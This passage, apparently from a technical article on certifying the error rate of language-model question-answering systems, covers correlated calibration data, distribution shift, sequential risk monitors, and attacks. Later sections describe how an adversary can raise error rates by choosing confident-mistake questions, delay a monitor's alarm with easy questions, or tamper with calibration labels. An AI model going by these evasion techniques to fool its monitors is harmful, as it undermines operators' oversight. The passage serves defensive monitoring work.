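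The studies also remove awkward questions before testing. Lee and colleagues dropped 169 of 2,500 attempts at mathematics problems because they ended without a readable answer. Most of these had reached the length limit. Dropping them doesn't affect selective risk, because the system would have given no answer. But a user would see them as abstentions, and counting them lowers the main coverage figure from 76% to about 71%. Bourigault and colleagues left out 122 of 500 problems, including those that depended on a diagram or asked for a proof. For BalanceRAG, Jia and colleagues built each document collection from the evidence that came with the dataset, so on SQuAD v2 the collection contains the answer passage by design. A hospital can't be sure that its own documents will contain the answer.

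A benchmark like CommonsenseQA also gives every question five options and one agreed answer, so software can grade thousands of answers at almost no cost. A hospital that wanted 5,000 graded answers to its own staff's questions would have to pay experts to produce them. If it used the few hundred it could more easily afford, choosing among 23 or 125 rules would reduce its coverage much more than it reduced the coverage of any of these systems except CovCal.

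## What if the calibration answers are not independent?

The proof begins by multiplying the probabilities of the outcomes on the calibration questions, which is correct only if the questions are independent draws. If answers tend to be right or wrong together, the number of errors k no longer follows a binomial distribution given m, so the rest of the proof, which assumes that distribution, doesn't apply.

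Suppose the hospital's 50 accepted answers are really ten questions copied five times, and the system answers all five copies of a question alike. A rule with a selective risk of 10% still makes five errors on average, but they come in batches of five. The test allows one error in 50, so the rule passes only if the system gets all ten questions right, which has probability 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. With 50 independent answers, the rule would pass with probability 0.034. If all 50 answers were right, the software would report p = 0.0052, although the evidence amounts to ten right answers.

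Medical researchers face the same problem when they survey several patients from each practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that ignoring the grouping makes p-values too small, and that measuring more than one patient per practice would not help if all the patients in a practice were identical.

### Where related answers come from

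Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but near copies are common in test data for language models. Because graded questions are expensive, a team may reuse each one by running several models on it or sampling one model several times. It may also paraphrase questions, or fill one template with different names and numbers. Dozens of questions may concern the same document, and a system that misreads it may get many of them wrong. Logged questions also arrive in bursts, as when forty nurses ask about the same drug in one afternoon after a recall.

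Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, arrives at the same minimum for safety tests as the binomial test, 299 clean results for a 1% target, but requires the trials to be approximately independent. Thirty harmful requests, each reworded ten times, would make 300 prompts but would not meet that requirement.

### How much are related answers worth?

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the variance in errors that lies between groups of related answers rather than within them. It is also the correlation between the errors of two answers from the same group. If one answer is wrong, another from its group is wrong with probability R + ρ(1 − R). With R = 10% and ρ = 0.45, this probability is about 50%.

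Suppose each group contains g answers. Each answer's error has variance v = R(1 − R), and each pair of errors in a group has covariance ρv. The variance of the group's error count adds up g variances and g(g − 1) covariances:

gv + g(g − 1)ρv = gv × (1 + (g − 1)ρ).

For independent answers it would be gv. The ratio of the two, 1 + (g − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives an *effective sample size*. With five answers per problem and ρ = 0.45, the design effect is 2.8, so 200 answers give about as much information as 71 independent ones.

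Adding more answers to the same questions soon stops helping, because a group's effective size can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.2 when ρ = 0.45. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge each item ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, which made ten judgments of one item equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones.

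The effect varies widely across other groupings. *Who Gets Named* (2026) gave four models 120 prompts, five times each, and found a correlation of 0.26, which reduced 2,400 answers to an effective 407. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation is around 0.9, so the benchmark's effective size is only about 130 questions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no effect in a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, because prompts were seldom reused.

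The next table shows how such correlations affect the hospital's test. It assumes ten questions with five accepted answers each, and a rule with a selective risk of exactly 10%. Each question has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, so its error count is *beta-binomial*.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that the rule passes at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.037 | 4.3% |
| 0.10 | 6.1% |
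| 0.45 | 17% |
| 0.74 | 27% |
| 1 | 35% |

The correlations of 0.74, for school mathematics problems made from the same template, and 0.037, for programming tasks from the same code repository, come from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). A correlation of 0.037 is nearly harmless in groups of five, but it would give a design effect of 4.7 with 100 tasks from each repository.

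Qiu also found that an ordinary confidence interval with a nominal level of 95% contained the true score 99% of the time when 100 mathematics problems came from 100 different templates, but only 51% of the time when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the intervals alone.

Putting an effective sample size into the binomial formula is a useful rough check, but it isn't a proof. The design effect corrects the variance, but the p-value depends on the probability of very few errors, which can differ between two error distributions with the same variance. The operator also has to estimate ρ, the correlation among *accepted* answers, often from a handful of mistakes. This correlation may be higher than the correlation among all answers. For example, a rule that accepts an answer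 when fresh attempts agree with it removes most scattered mistakes but keeps those the model repeats every time.

### PriceCheck counted by problem

PriceCheck's calibration data are grouped in this way because five versions of one model attempted the same problems. Lee and colleagues measured an intraclass correlation of 0.45 over 492 problems, with an average of 4.74 answers each. They then used the whole pool of answers to compare three 95% upper bounds on the selective risk of eleven rules.

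The answer-level bound is the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound. The one-per-problem bound is the average of 5,000 Clopper–Pearson bounds, each computed from one randomly chosen answer per problem. The problem-count bound divides the number of errors and the number of accepted answers by the average number of accepted answers per problem. For example, the adaptive vote accepted 1,857 answers to 390 problems, or 4.76 per problem, and ten of the answers were wrong. The calculation therefore uses 2.1 errors in 390 answers, with a version of the binomial formula that allows fractions.

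| Rule | Accepted answers | Wrong | Problems | Answer-level bound | One-per-problem bound | Problem-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fresh solutions must agree | 1,665 | 3 | 341 | 0.47% | 1.27% | 1.20% |
| Adaptive vote | 1,857 | 10 | 390 | 0.91% | 1.92% | 1.64% |
| Cascade that tries a smaller model first | 1,798 | 7 | 375 | 0.73% | 1.44% | 1.45% |
| Reward model for steps | 1,724 | 16 | 418 | 1.41% | 2.46% | 2.14% |

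Counting by problem made the bounds for the eleven rules 1.26 to 2.58 times as large but did not change their order. Lee and colleagues conclude that PriceCheck keeps its advantage over the reward model, and these figures support that conclusion.

If each problem counted once, none of the rules that PriceCheck selected at the 1.5% target could pass. With the correction for testing 23 rules, a certificate at 1.5% requires at least 406 independent answers without an error, and none of these rules accepts answers to more than 390 problems in the entire pool. The adaptive vote, which PriceCheck selected on seven of its 15 splits at this target, would fail even without the correction and with the whole pool as calibration data, because its problem-count bound is 1.64%, above the target.

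In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Lee and colleagues kept one randomly chosen calibration answer per problem and repeated the choice 20 times on each of the 15 splits. In these 300 trials, the Bonferroni procedure certified nothing at the 1.5% target. Testing the rules in an order fixed using data from other problems gave certificates in at most 23 trials. PriceCheck's certificates on all 15 splits therefore depend on treating related answers as independent. The rules may well be as accurate as they look, but 492 problems are too few to certify their accuracy at this target with that many rules.

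Lee and colleagues also used simulations to check whether the problem-count method gives too many false certificates. They simulated calibration sets of 490 problems, took the number of accepted answers per problem from the real data, and drew the errors from beta-binomial distributions with correlations of 0.45, 0.8 and 1. The simulated rules had a selective risk exactly at the target of 1.5% or 2%. Over 200,000 repetitions of each setting, the method certified at most 3.6% of such rules at a nominal 5%, and at most 0.12% at the corrected level of 0.22%. Concentrating the errors in problems with many accepted answers, or with few, didn't push the rates above these limits.

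These results are reassuring for data like PriceCheck's, but they don't establish a general guarantee, as Lee and colleagues state. Each PriceCheck problem has at most five answers, so no single problem can dominate. Suppose instead that a hospital asks 45 questions about each of ten long documents and one about each of 50 short ones. The system gets all the questions about a document right or all of them wrong. It never fails on the short documents and fails on each long one with probability 1/9. Its error rate over the 500 questions is 10%, but it makes no errors in calibration with probability (8/9)^10 ≈ 31%. Treating the documents as 60 trials without an error gives a p-value of 0.002, so at least 31% of such calibrations would end in a certificate.

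### What each remedy certifies

The simplest remedy is to keep one answer per question, chosen at random before anyone runs the acceptance rule or looks at a grade. If the questions are independent, so are the remaining answers, and the original proof applies. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) uses the same idea for prediction sets and calls it simple and valid, though the method ignores most of the data. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) adds that the result can vary a lot with the random choice.

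Averaging over many random choices reduces that variation but weakens the guarantee. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* proves only that its averaged prediction sets have an error probability of at most twice the nominal level, although the sets did better in practice. The equivalent precaution here is to double the average p-value before comparing it with δ. PriceCheck's averaged bound kept its nominal 95% confidence in simulations with true risks from 0.55% to 5%.

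Keeping one answer per group also gives every group equal weight. In the example with 60 documents, the test then certifies the error rate on a random question about a random document, which is 1.9%. Staff who ask most of their questions about the long documents would still get wrong answers about 10% of the time. The two rates agree when every group has the same number of answers.

Another remedy keeps all the answers but gives each question a single loss. Suppose each question has g answers, each scored as in LEC: 1 − α if accepted and wrong, −α if accepted and right, and zero if rejected. Averaging the g scores and adding α gives a number Y between 0 and 1. If R ≥ α, the expected value of Y is at least α. The questions are independent, so Chernoff's bound gives, for n questions with average Ȳ and any y below α,

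P(Ȳ ≤ y) ≤ exp(−n × KL(y ‖ α)).

The operator certifies the rule if the right-hand side, computed at the observed average, is at most δ. Answers to the same question may depend on one another in any way. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* uses this loss and bound, with one answer per question, to certify its anchor.

This test certifies the selective risk over all the answers without a random choice, but it can require many more questions. For a 10% target and δ = 0.05, it needs 29 questions if the rule accepts every answer and all are right, as the binomial test does. If the rule accepts half the answers and all of those are right, it needs 180 questions, whereas keeping one answer per question would take about 58 to yield the required 29 accepted answers.

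A whole conversation can naturally be counted as wrong if it contains any wrong accepted answer. The binomial test then certifies the share of wrong conversations among those with at least one accepted answer. *CP-Agent* (2026), a system that solves programming problems over several steps, similarly counts at most one calibration result from each attempt at each step. Its Clopper–Pearson bounds therefore require different attempts to be independent, but not the steps within one attempt.

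Cluster-aware bounds use more of the data but require an assumption about how errors are related. Qiu estimated ρ on separate pilot data and widened ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For mathematics problems concentrated on a few templates, this restored coverage of the average score to between 93% and 98%. Repeatedly resampling whole templates, which estimates the variation from the test data alone, worked less well, with 85% coverage for ten templates. For programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage with two repositories. Coverage was zero with one repository, because a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ.

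If the hospital can collect enough separate questions, keeping one answer per question seems the best default, because the guarantee then doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

### Exchangeable answers can still break the test

Shuffling the calibration set is not enough to make the binomial test valid, although several of the averaged guarantees require only exchangeability. Suppose the system depends on a search service that works on half of all days and returns old documents without warning on the other half. The error rate among accepted answers is zero on days when the service works and 20% on the other days, so the average selective risk is 10%. The hospital collects all 50 accepted answers on one day. These answers are exchangeable because shuffling them does not change their joint distribution.

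The rule passes every time on a good day and with probability 0.02% on a bad day, so overall it passes just over half the time, compared with 3.4% for independent answers. Raising the bad-day error rate to 21% would put the average risk above the target, and the rule would still pass half the time. Collecting 5,000 answers on the same day wouldn't help, because on a good day the model makes no errors, however many answers are collected.

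*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging several distributions under which data are independent usually produces data that are exchangeable but not independent. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence arises from such a mixture. Given the state of the search service, the 50 answers are independent, so the test correctly certifies the error rate in that state. The certificate holds for as long as that state lasts, but it is not valid for the average error rate over future days.

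The correlation between two answers from the same day is only 0.11 here, but all 50 answers come from one day, so their effective sample size is about eight. This correlation can't be detected from the calibration set because the set covers only that day. Taking one question from each of 50 separate days would solve the problem if the service's state varied independently from day to day.

A guarantee that holds on average can still hold without independence, because it averages over favorable and unfavorable calibration samples. *Learn then Bet* (2026) notes that exchangeability alone doesn't generally make prediction sets reliable conditional on the particular data used to build them.

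### Unequal difficulty is mostly harmless

Some departures from identical, independent draws make the test more cautious. The proof covers a random mixture of routine questions with a 2% error rate and obscure ones with an 18% error rate. Suppose the hospital instead fixes the mix at 25 of each, and the rule accepts all 50. The probability of at most one error is then 3.0%, slightly below the 3.4% for 50 answers that each have a 10% chance of being wrong.

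Hoeffding (1956), in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, proved the general result. Let S be the number of errors in m independent answers whose error rates average p̄. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, state the part that matters here:

P(S ≤ k) ≤ P(Bin(m, p̄) ≤ k) whenever k ≤ m·p̄ − 1.

The condition means that k must be at least one below the expected number of errors. At or above the expected number, the inequality reverses. The result holds because unequal rates reduce the variance of S. Tang and Tang show that this variance is m·p̄(1 − p̄) minus the sum of the squared differences between each rate and the average. In the hospital's example, the variance falls from 4.5 to 4.18, so unusually good records become rarer.

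The test passes a rule only when the error count is in this range. A bound in *Another look at binomial and related distributions* (Wiklund, 2023) implies that a binomial variable is at or below its mean with probability at least 1/4, provided the mean is at most m − 1. If δ is below 1/4, a passing count must therefore be at most mα − 1. With 50 answers and a 10% target, Hoeffding's condition allows up to four errors, while the test allows only one. If p̄ is above α, the condition still holds, and stochastic ordering completes the proof as before.

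Drawing a calibration set at random from a fixed list of questions has a similar effect. The draws are slightly dependent, because each hard question drawn leaves fewer hard ones in the list. But the sample resembles the list more closely than independent draws would, so the test is conservative about the error rate on that list.

The guarantee from Hoeffding's theorem applies to the hospital's use only if p̄, the average error rate of the answers accepted during calibration, matches the average among answers accepted in use. If nine in ten staff questions are obscure, the error rate will be 16.4% instead of the balanced set's 10%, and a certificate based on that set does not apply to the higher rate.

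## What if deployed questions differ, or an adversary chooses them?

A certificate applies to the population that the calibration questions came from. Lee and colleagues' definition requires independent calibration answers from the population the system will face in use. If hospital staff later ask different questions, the proof doesn't cover the error rate on those questions, however large the calibration set was.

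Take the figures from the earlier example of adults and children, but for easy and hard questions: 90% of the accepted calibration answers are to easy questions, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are to hard ones, with a 40% error rate. The selective risk is again 5.8%, below the 10% target. A year later, hard questions make up 30% of the accepted answers, and the selective risk is

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 13.4%.

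The model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question are the same as before, but the rule misses its target when more than 21% of the accepted answers are to hard questions.

The problem predates certificates for language models. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* recounts that Kamath and colleagues (2020) studied selective question answering on unfamiliar domains and trained a model on both familiar and unfamiliar examples to predict errors.

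### What can change after calibration

New users bring new topics. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers. The models were wrong on at least 40% of inputs from the new datasets, so even with a perfect uncertainty score they would have had to abstain on at least a third of them to meet the target. Fixed thresholds also missed the target in 15 of 25 cases with milder changes, where the calibration and test data came from different dates or source documents.

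In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options. They certified thresholds for a target error rate of 10%, then changed the topics, the mix of correct answers or the options. They ran 27 tests per model, covering nine changed settings and three training runs. With thresholds on a score that combined several signals, the error rate exceeded the target in 5 tests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. With thresholds on the model's top probability, it did so in 15 and 5 tests, respectively. On two sets of questions with many options, even the most confident 5% of the smaller model's answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have made the system both safe and useful. When the researchers removed the correct option from the list, the models still gave answers, necessarily wrong, to most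 of the questions.

A new prompt can also raise the error rate. Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B that gave an error rate of 7.3% on science exam questions. When they kept the threshold but told the model to reason step by step, the error rate rose to 20.3%, even though the system answered fewer questions. With a prompt in formal academic language, the error rate was 7.8%. Salem and colleagues attribute the rise under the reasoning prompt to higher uncertainty scores, but higher scores alone would only make a fixed threshold stricter. Either the model made more mistakes or its scores became less reliable at separating wrong answers from right ones.

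A company that hosts a model may also replace it without telling its customers. The hospital can catch this without grading any answers by rerunning a fixed list of questions each week and comparing the answers and scores. In a system with retrieval, such as BalanceRAG by Jia and colleagues, the certificate also depends on the document collection. If someone replaces a drug guideline, the system may give different answers to the same questions.

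Users can change the mix of answered questions by reacting to abstentions. Suppose the 5.8% risk came from 900 accepted answers to easy questions and 100 to hard ones, and the rule accepts 20% of hard questions, so staff asked 500 of them. Staff then learn to rephrase a question up to four times when the system abstains. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, the system now answers 67% of the hard questions, or 336. The selective risk rises to 12.3%, although staff want to know the same things. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies such feedback, in which a system's decisions change the population it faces. It proposes recalibrating repeatedly as the population responds, and tests this on predictions of credit default.

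### Certifying with a margin

If the operator can limit how much the mix will change, a stricter target can absorb the change. Divide the accepted answers into kinds, with kind i making up a share pᵢ in calibration and qᵢ in use, and let eᵢ be its error rate. If no kind becomes more than B times as common, then qᵢ ≤ B·pᵢ, and the selective risk in use is

Σ qᵢeᵢ ≤ B × Σ pᵢeᵢ = B·R.

For B = 2 and a 10% target, the hospital has to certify R at 5%. At δ = 0.05, that takes at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, compared with 29 for the original target. For B = 3, it takes 89. The stricter target also makes a good rule more likely to fail. With 100 accepted answers, a rule with a 2% risk has a 95% chance of passing the test for 10%, but only a 40% chance of passing the test for 5%.

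In the example, hard questions became three times as common, so the bound is 17.4%, above the actual 13.4%. The bound is exact only when all the errors are in the kinds that grow most. It requires the error rate within each kind to stay the same, so it does not cover a change of model or prompt. A kind of question that never appeared in calibration has pᵢ = 0, and no finite B covers it. The operator has to justify B from knowledge of the users, because the calibration data contain no information about the future mix of questions.

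Certifying easy and hard questions separately would avoid the need for B, but here the hard questions would fail certification, and the system would have to abstain on them.

### Reweighting the calibration questions

An operator who knows the new mix of questions can make the old calibration data resemble it. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) does this by *rejection sampling*. Each example has a weight w, which is the frequency of its kind in the new population divided by its frequency in the old one. The procedure keeps each example with probability w/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. The examples it keeps are independent draws from the new population, so the exact binomial bound applies to them.

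In the example, hard questions have weight 3 and easy ones 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Out of 300 accepted answers, the hospital keeps all 30 hard ones and about 26% of the 270 easy ones, which leaves 100 answers with the right mix. On average, this keeps 1/w_max of the data, here a third. The random choice of which answers to keep must not depend on their grades.

This method assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of questions changes but the chance of a wrong answer to any given question does not, so it can't correct for a new document collection. It also needs the true weights, which operators rarely know. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) puts an interval around each weight and requires the guarantee to hold for every combination of weights in the intervals, which makes decisions more cautious. If the hospital knew only that hard questions would make up between 25% and 35% of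 accepted answers, it would have to plan for 35%, where the selective risk is 15.3%.

Calibrating on newly labeled questions can let a model answer more than reweighting old ones does. Salem and colleagues calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on a hard exam benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and tested it on easier science questions. With the threshold from MMLU-Pro, the model answered 29% of the new questions, and reweighting the old data by estimated weights raised this to 38%. When calibrated only on new questions, it answered 28% with 50 calibration questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. With 25, fewer than the minimum of 29, it answered none.

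### Recalibrating

Recalibrating on new questions is the most direct remedy, and it works whether the questions or the system changed. In Salem and colleagues' experiment with the reasoning prompt, recalibration brought the error rate back down from 20.3% to 6.7%, but the share of questions answered fell from 67% to 36%.

Each recalibration adds to the chance of issuing a false certificate, as does each repeated attempt after a failed test. With monthly recalibration at δ = 0.05, that chance can reach 46% in a year. Testing at δ = 0.05/12 each month keeps it below 5%, but a 10% error target then requires at least 53 error-free answers instead of 29.

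A hospital that doesn't know how often it will recalibrate can test each period at a smaller level than the last. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, give the jth period a share 6/(π²j²) of δ, and these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many periods. Certifying a single rule then takes at least 34 error-free answers in the first period and 81 in the twelfth. Halving the level each time, as suggested earlier for repeated attempts, would require 108 in the twelfth.

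Saeed and colleagues recertified their models on 160 held-out questions per topic after further training, and call the result fragile. On one topic, the smaller model answered only five of 400 test questions and got two of them wrong. The system guesses each question's topic, so it probably accepted these five answers under a threshold certified for another topic, and the small held-out sample may not be the cause. At their δ of 0.1, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted answers to pass, so one certified on this topic should accept around 14% of its questions or more. On its original tasks, the same model got 11.6% of its 258 answers wrong. A rule with a true error rate exactly at the 10% target would do at least that badly about a fifth of the time.

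Another approach is to adjust the threshold after every graded answer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* tried seven step sizes for this adjustment, and each missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, the same number as a fixed threshold. On the milder changes, adjustment reduced the misses from 15 of 25 cases to one. However, the update as printed is backwards, because it loosens the rule after an error and tightens it after a right answer. If the experiments used that version, they don't show how well a correct one would do.

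### A monitor that can run for ever

Between calibrations, the hospital can grade some of the answers the system gives and watch for a rise in the error rate. Repeating the binomial test after every answer would cause too many false alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore harmless changes and allow continuous checking without raising the false-alarm rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe such a monitor in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*.

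The monitor keeps a running score M, which starts at 1. After each graded answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + b(error − α),

where "error" is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/δ. The number b is positive and at most 1/α, so the score never becomes negative. The operator may change b along the way, using only answers already graded.

With b = 2, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a wrong answer multiplies the score by 2.8, a right one multiplies it by 0.8, and the alarm level is 20. Three errors at the start raise the score to 2.8, 7.84 and then 21.95, which triggers the alarm. If one right answer comes first, the next three errors raise the score only to 17.6. The score changes like a gambler's money when betting on errors at odds that are fair if the error rate is exactly 10%.

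The null hypothesis is now that the system is safe, the reverse of the one used for certification. Let rₜ be the probability that the tth graded answer is wrong, given everything that happened before it. If rₜ ≤ α for every t, then

E[Mₜ | past] = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + b(rₜ − α)) ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

A *nonnegative supermartingale* is a sequence that can't be negative and never rises on average. *Ville's inequality* states that if such a sequence starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses the same inequality and alarm level to check other systems while they run.

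To prove the inequality, freeze the score when it first reaches 1/δ. Freezing replaces later factors, which average at most 1, with factors of exactly 1, so the frozen score still has an expected value of at most 1 after any number T of answers. If the alarm has gone off by then, the frozen score is at least 1/δ. Otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

1 ≥ E[frozen score] ≥ (1/δ) × P(alarm by answer T),

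and the probability of an alarm by answer T is at most δ. Because this limit is the same for every T, it also holds for a monitor that runs for ever.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) contrasts this with Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single check at a time chosen in advance. The proof requires the risk to stay at or below α at each step, but it doesn't require independent answers. Timans and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers one threshold over time, not a choice among several. A hospital that monitors ten thresholds and switches to one that hasn't raised an alarm needs a further correction.

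### How quickly does the alarm go off?

A large b reacts quickly to a large increase in errors but may miss a small one. If the error rate in use is r, the logarithm of the score changes per answer by an average of

r × ln(1 + b(1 − α)) + (1 − r) × ln(1 − bα).

If this number is positive, dividing ln(1/δ) by it gives the approximate number of graded answers before the alarm. The table assumes that the monitor starts when the change happens.

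| Error rate in use | Graded answers before the alarm, b = 0.4 | Graded answers before the alarm, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.4% | about 510 | probably never |
| 20% | about 105 | about 110 |
| 40% | about 30 | about 11 |

With b = 2, the score tends to shrink at any error rate below 17.8%. At 13.4%, it has at most about a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 20. The absence of an alarm is therefore poor evidence of safety, especially when the error rate may be only slightly above the target. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a different monitor also detects larger increases in the error rate sooner, on average. The hospital can run both versions of its own monitor and average their scores, because the average is also a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1.

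A long good run also makes the monitor slow. After 100 right answers with b = 2, the score is about 0.0000000002, and it would take 25 errors in a row to raise the alarm. One solution is to start a new score at every answer and add them all up, as *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) does when monitoring lending models. The operator needs to store only the total L, which follows the rule

Lₜ = (Lₜ₋₁ + 1) × (1 + b(error − α)).

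While the system is safe, L grows by at most 1 per answer on average, so with an alarm level of 1,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1,000 graded answers. After 100 right answers, L is close to 4, and six errors in a row then raise it above 1,000. But the operator no longer has a guarantee that a safe system will probably never cause an alarm.

### Paying for labels

The monitor can count only graded answers. If experts grade a random tenth of the accepted answers, an alarm that requires 510 graded answers will come after about 5,100 accepted ones. At an error rate of 13.4%, about 680 of those would be wrong. The experts have to choose at random, because grading only the answers that users complain about would make the error rate look much higher than it is.

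*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplements a few human labels with labels from another language model. In one test on a question-answering model, harder questions began at step 200 and the risk crossed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method raised it at about step 530. More accurate labelling models shortened the delay.

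*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a limited number of labels to compute an upper bound on the share of questions that the system both accepts and gets wrong, and a lower bound on the share it accepts. Dividing the first by the second gives an upper bound on selective risk. For instance, if the bounds are 4% and 50%, the selective risk is at most 8%.

Software can also look for changes without labels, but it can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. When Saeed and colleagues changed how often each answer was correct in a set of news articles, accuracy did not fall below its usual level, but a test on the frequencies of the models' predicted answers detected the change in 95% to 99% of streams. When they removed the correct option, so that every answer was wrong, the detector that looked for unfamiliar text flagged none of the questions, because only the options had changed.

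### Certifying a model that keeps changing

The bet can also run in reverse. Multiplying the score by 1 − b(error − α) after each answer makes it grow with right answers, and the rule is certified once the score reaches 1/δ. For a 10% target, the largest possible b is 1/0.9. Each right answer then multiplies the score by 1/0.9, so it reaches 20 after 29 right answers, the same minimum as the binomial test. But a single error reduces the score to zero for good. Khosravi and Huo allow at most half that bet, so an error only halves the score. This raises the minimum to 56 right answers, and the operator may check the score after every answer.

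The method is for models that continue to learn in use, such as a hospital's model with weekly updates. Each threshold has its own score, and a program checks every proposed answer. If the check finishes in time, the operator could simply withhold the answers that fail it. The theorem limits the observed error rate among released answers to α plus a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, provided the risk drifts only slightly within each period.

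*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* tested a related method on its 16 transfers, and the method never missed the target. On other data, where the target was achievable, the method answered 65% to 97% of inputs. It needed the correct answer to every question, including those on which the system abstained. The paper proves that no method can guarantee the target under arbitrary change if it has labels only for the answers it gives. Such a method can get labels for the new questions only by answering some of them, and those answers may all be wrong.

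### Someone who looks for confident mistakes

A certificate at 10% allows one accepted answer in ten to be wrong. Someone who finds a few of the questions that produce those errors can ask only those, raising the error rate on their questions to nearly 100%. No useful value of B limits this change in the mix of questions. Such questions may not be hard to find. Those that received unanimous wrong answers in the medical study mentioned earlier are examples.

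If a share a of all accepted answers goes to an attacker who always succeeds, the overall selective risk is

(1 − a)R + a.

With R = 5.8%, an attacker who receives 4.5% of the accepted answers pushes the total error rate above 10%. An operator who can cap the attacker's share, for instance by limiting how many questions each account may ask, can compensate by certifying the ordinary questions at a lower error rate. With a cap of 2%, certifying them at 8.1% keeps the total below 10%, but raises the minimum number of error-free answers needed from 29 to 36.

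An attacker may also alter questions to make the model sound more confident. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied the confidence that models express in words or numbers. The models rarely reported low confidence even without an attack, and asking them to rate it on a scale, or in a separate step after the answer, gave little protection. Adding attacked questions to the calibration set helps only against similar attacks.

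The harm depends on who relies on the answers. An attacker who tricks the system into a wrong answer that only they see does little harm. The harm is greater if the attacker can change the documents that the system retrieves for other people, or if an answer automatically triggers a payment.

The monitor's false-alarm bound still holds when an attacker chooses the questions, because the proof allows each question to depend on everything before it. But an attacker can delay an alarm by first asking many easy questions to drive the score down, which is another reason to start new scores regularly.

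### Someone who tampers with the calibration data

An attacker who can edit the calibration set can get a rule certified when its error rate is too high, without fooling the model. A rule with a selective risk of 15% makes seven or eight errors in 50 accepted answers on average. If the attacker relabels all but one of them as right, the test gives p = 0.0338 and the rule is certified. Replacing hard questions with easy ones has a similar effect, even if every label is correct. The binomial test can't detect either kind of tampering, because it uses only the number of accepted answers and the number of errors among them.

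The test can allow for a limited amount of tampering. Suppose the hospital is sure that nobody could have altered more than c of the calibration examples. It then adds c to the number of errors and computes

p = P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k + c).

Adding c to the error count gives a p-value at least as large as the one from the unaltered data. Turning a wrong answer into a right one hides one error, which the added c offsets. Replacing an abstention with a right answer adds one accepted answer without an error, which lowers the p-value less than hiding an error would. So the p-value remains valid after any c changes.

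If we allow for three altered examples, we must treat a record with no errors as if it had three, which raises the minimum for a 10% target from 29 accepted answers to 76. With 50 accepted answers, we can't certify the system at that target if we allow for even two alterations. It is easier to prevent tampering by having someone with no stake in the result draw the questions and keep the grades. That person should also hide the questions from the system's developers, who could otherwise tune the system to them.

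## What if the correctness labels are wrong?

The binomial test counts answers labelled wrong. The label may come from exact matching against a reference answer, a similarity score with a cutoff, an entailment model (which decides whether one statement implies another), a language model acting as judge, or a person. The proof still holds if we replace "wrong" with "labelled wrong" throughout, so the certificate bounds the rate of answers labelled wrong, which may be higher or lower than the true error rate.

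Suppose the reference answer to the aspirin question is "COX-1 and COX-2". Exact matching would mark "cyclooxygenase" wrong, although it names the same enzymes. A similarity score might instead mark "50 mg" correct when the reference answer is "5 mg".

### One set of answers, three error rates

Jia and colleagues graded the same TriviaQA answers in three ways: with a similarity model and a cutoff of 0.7, which is their default, with an entailment model, and with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 as a judge. The table shows the share of answers each grader marked wrong, first without retrieval and then with it.

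| Model | Similarity | Entailment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 19.8% | 12.8% → 26.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% → 21.3% | 37.8% → 25.9% | 26.2% → 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.0% → 13.0% | 23.5% → 14.5% | 19.2% → 25.2% |
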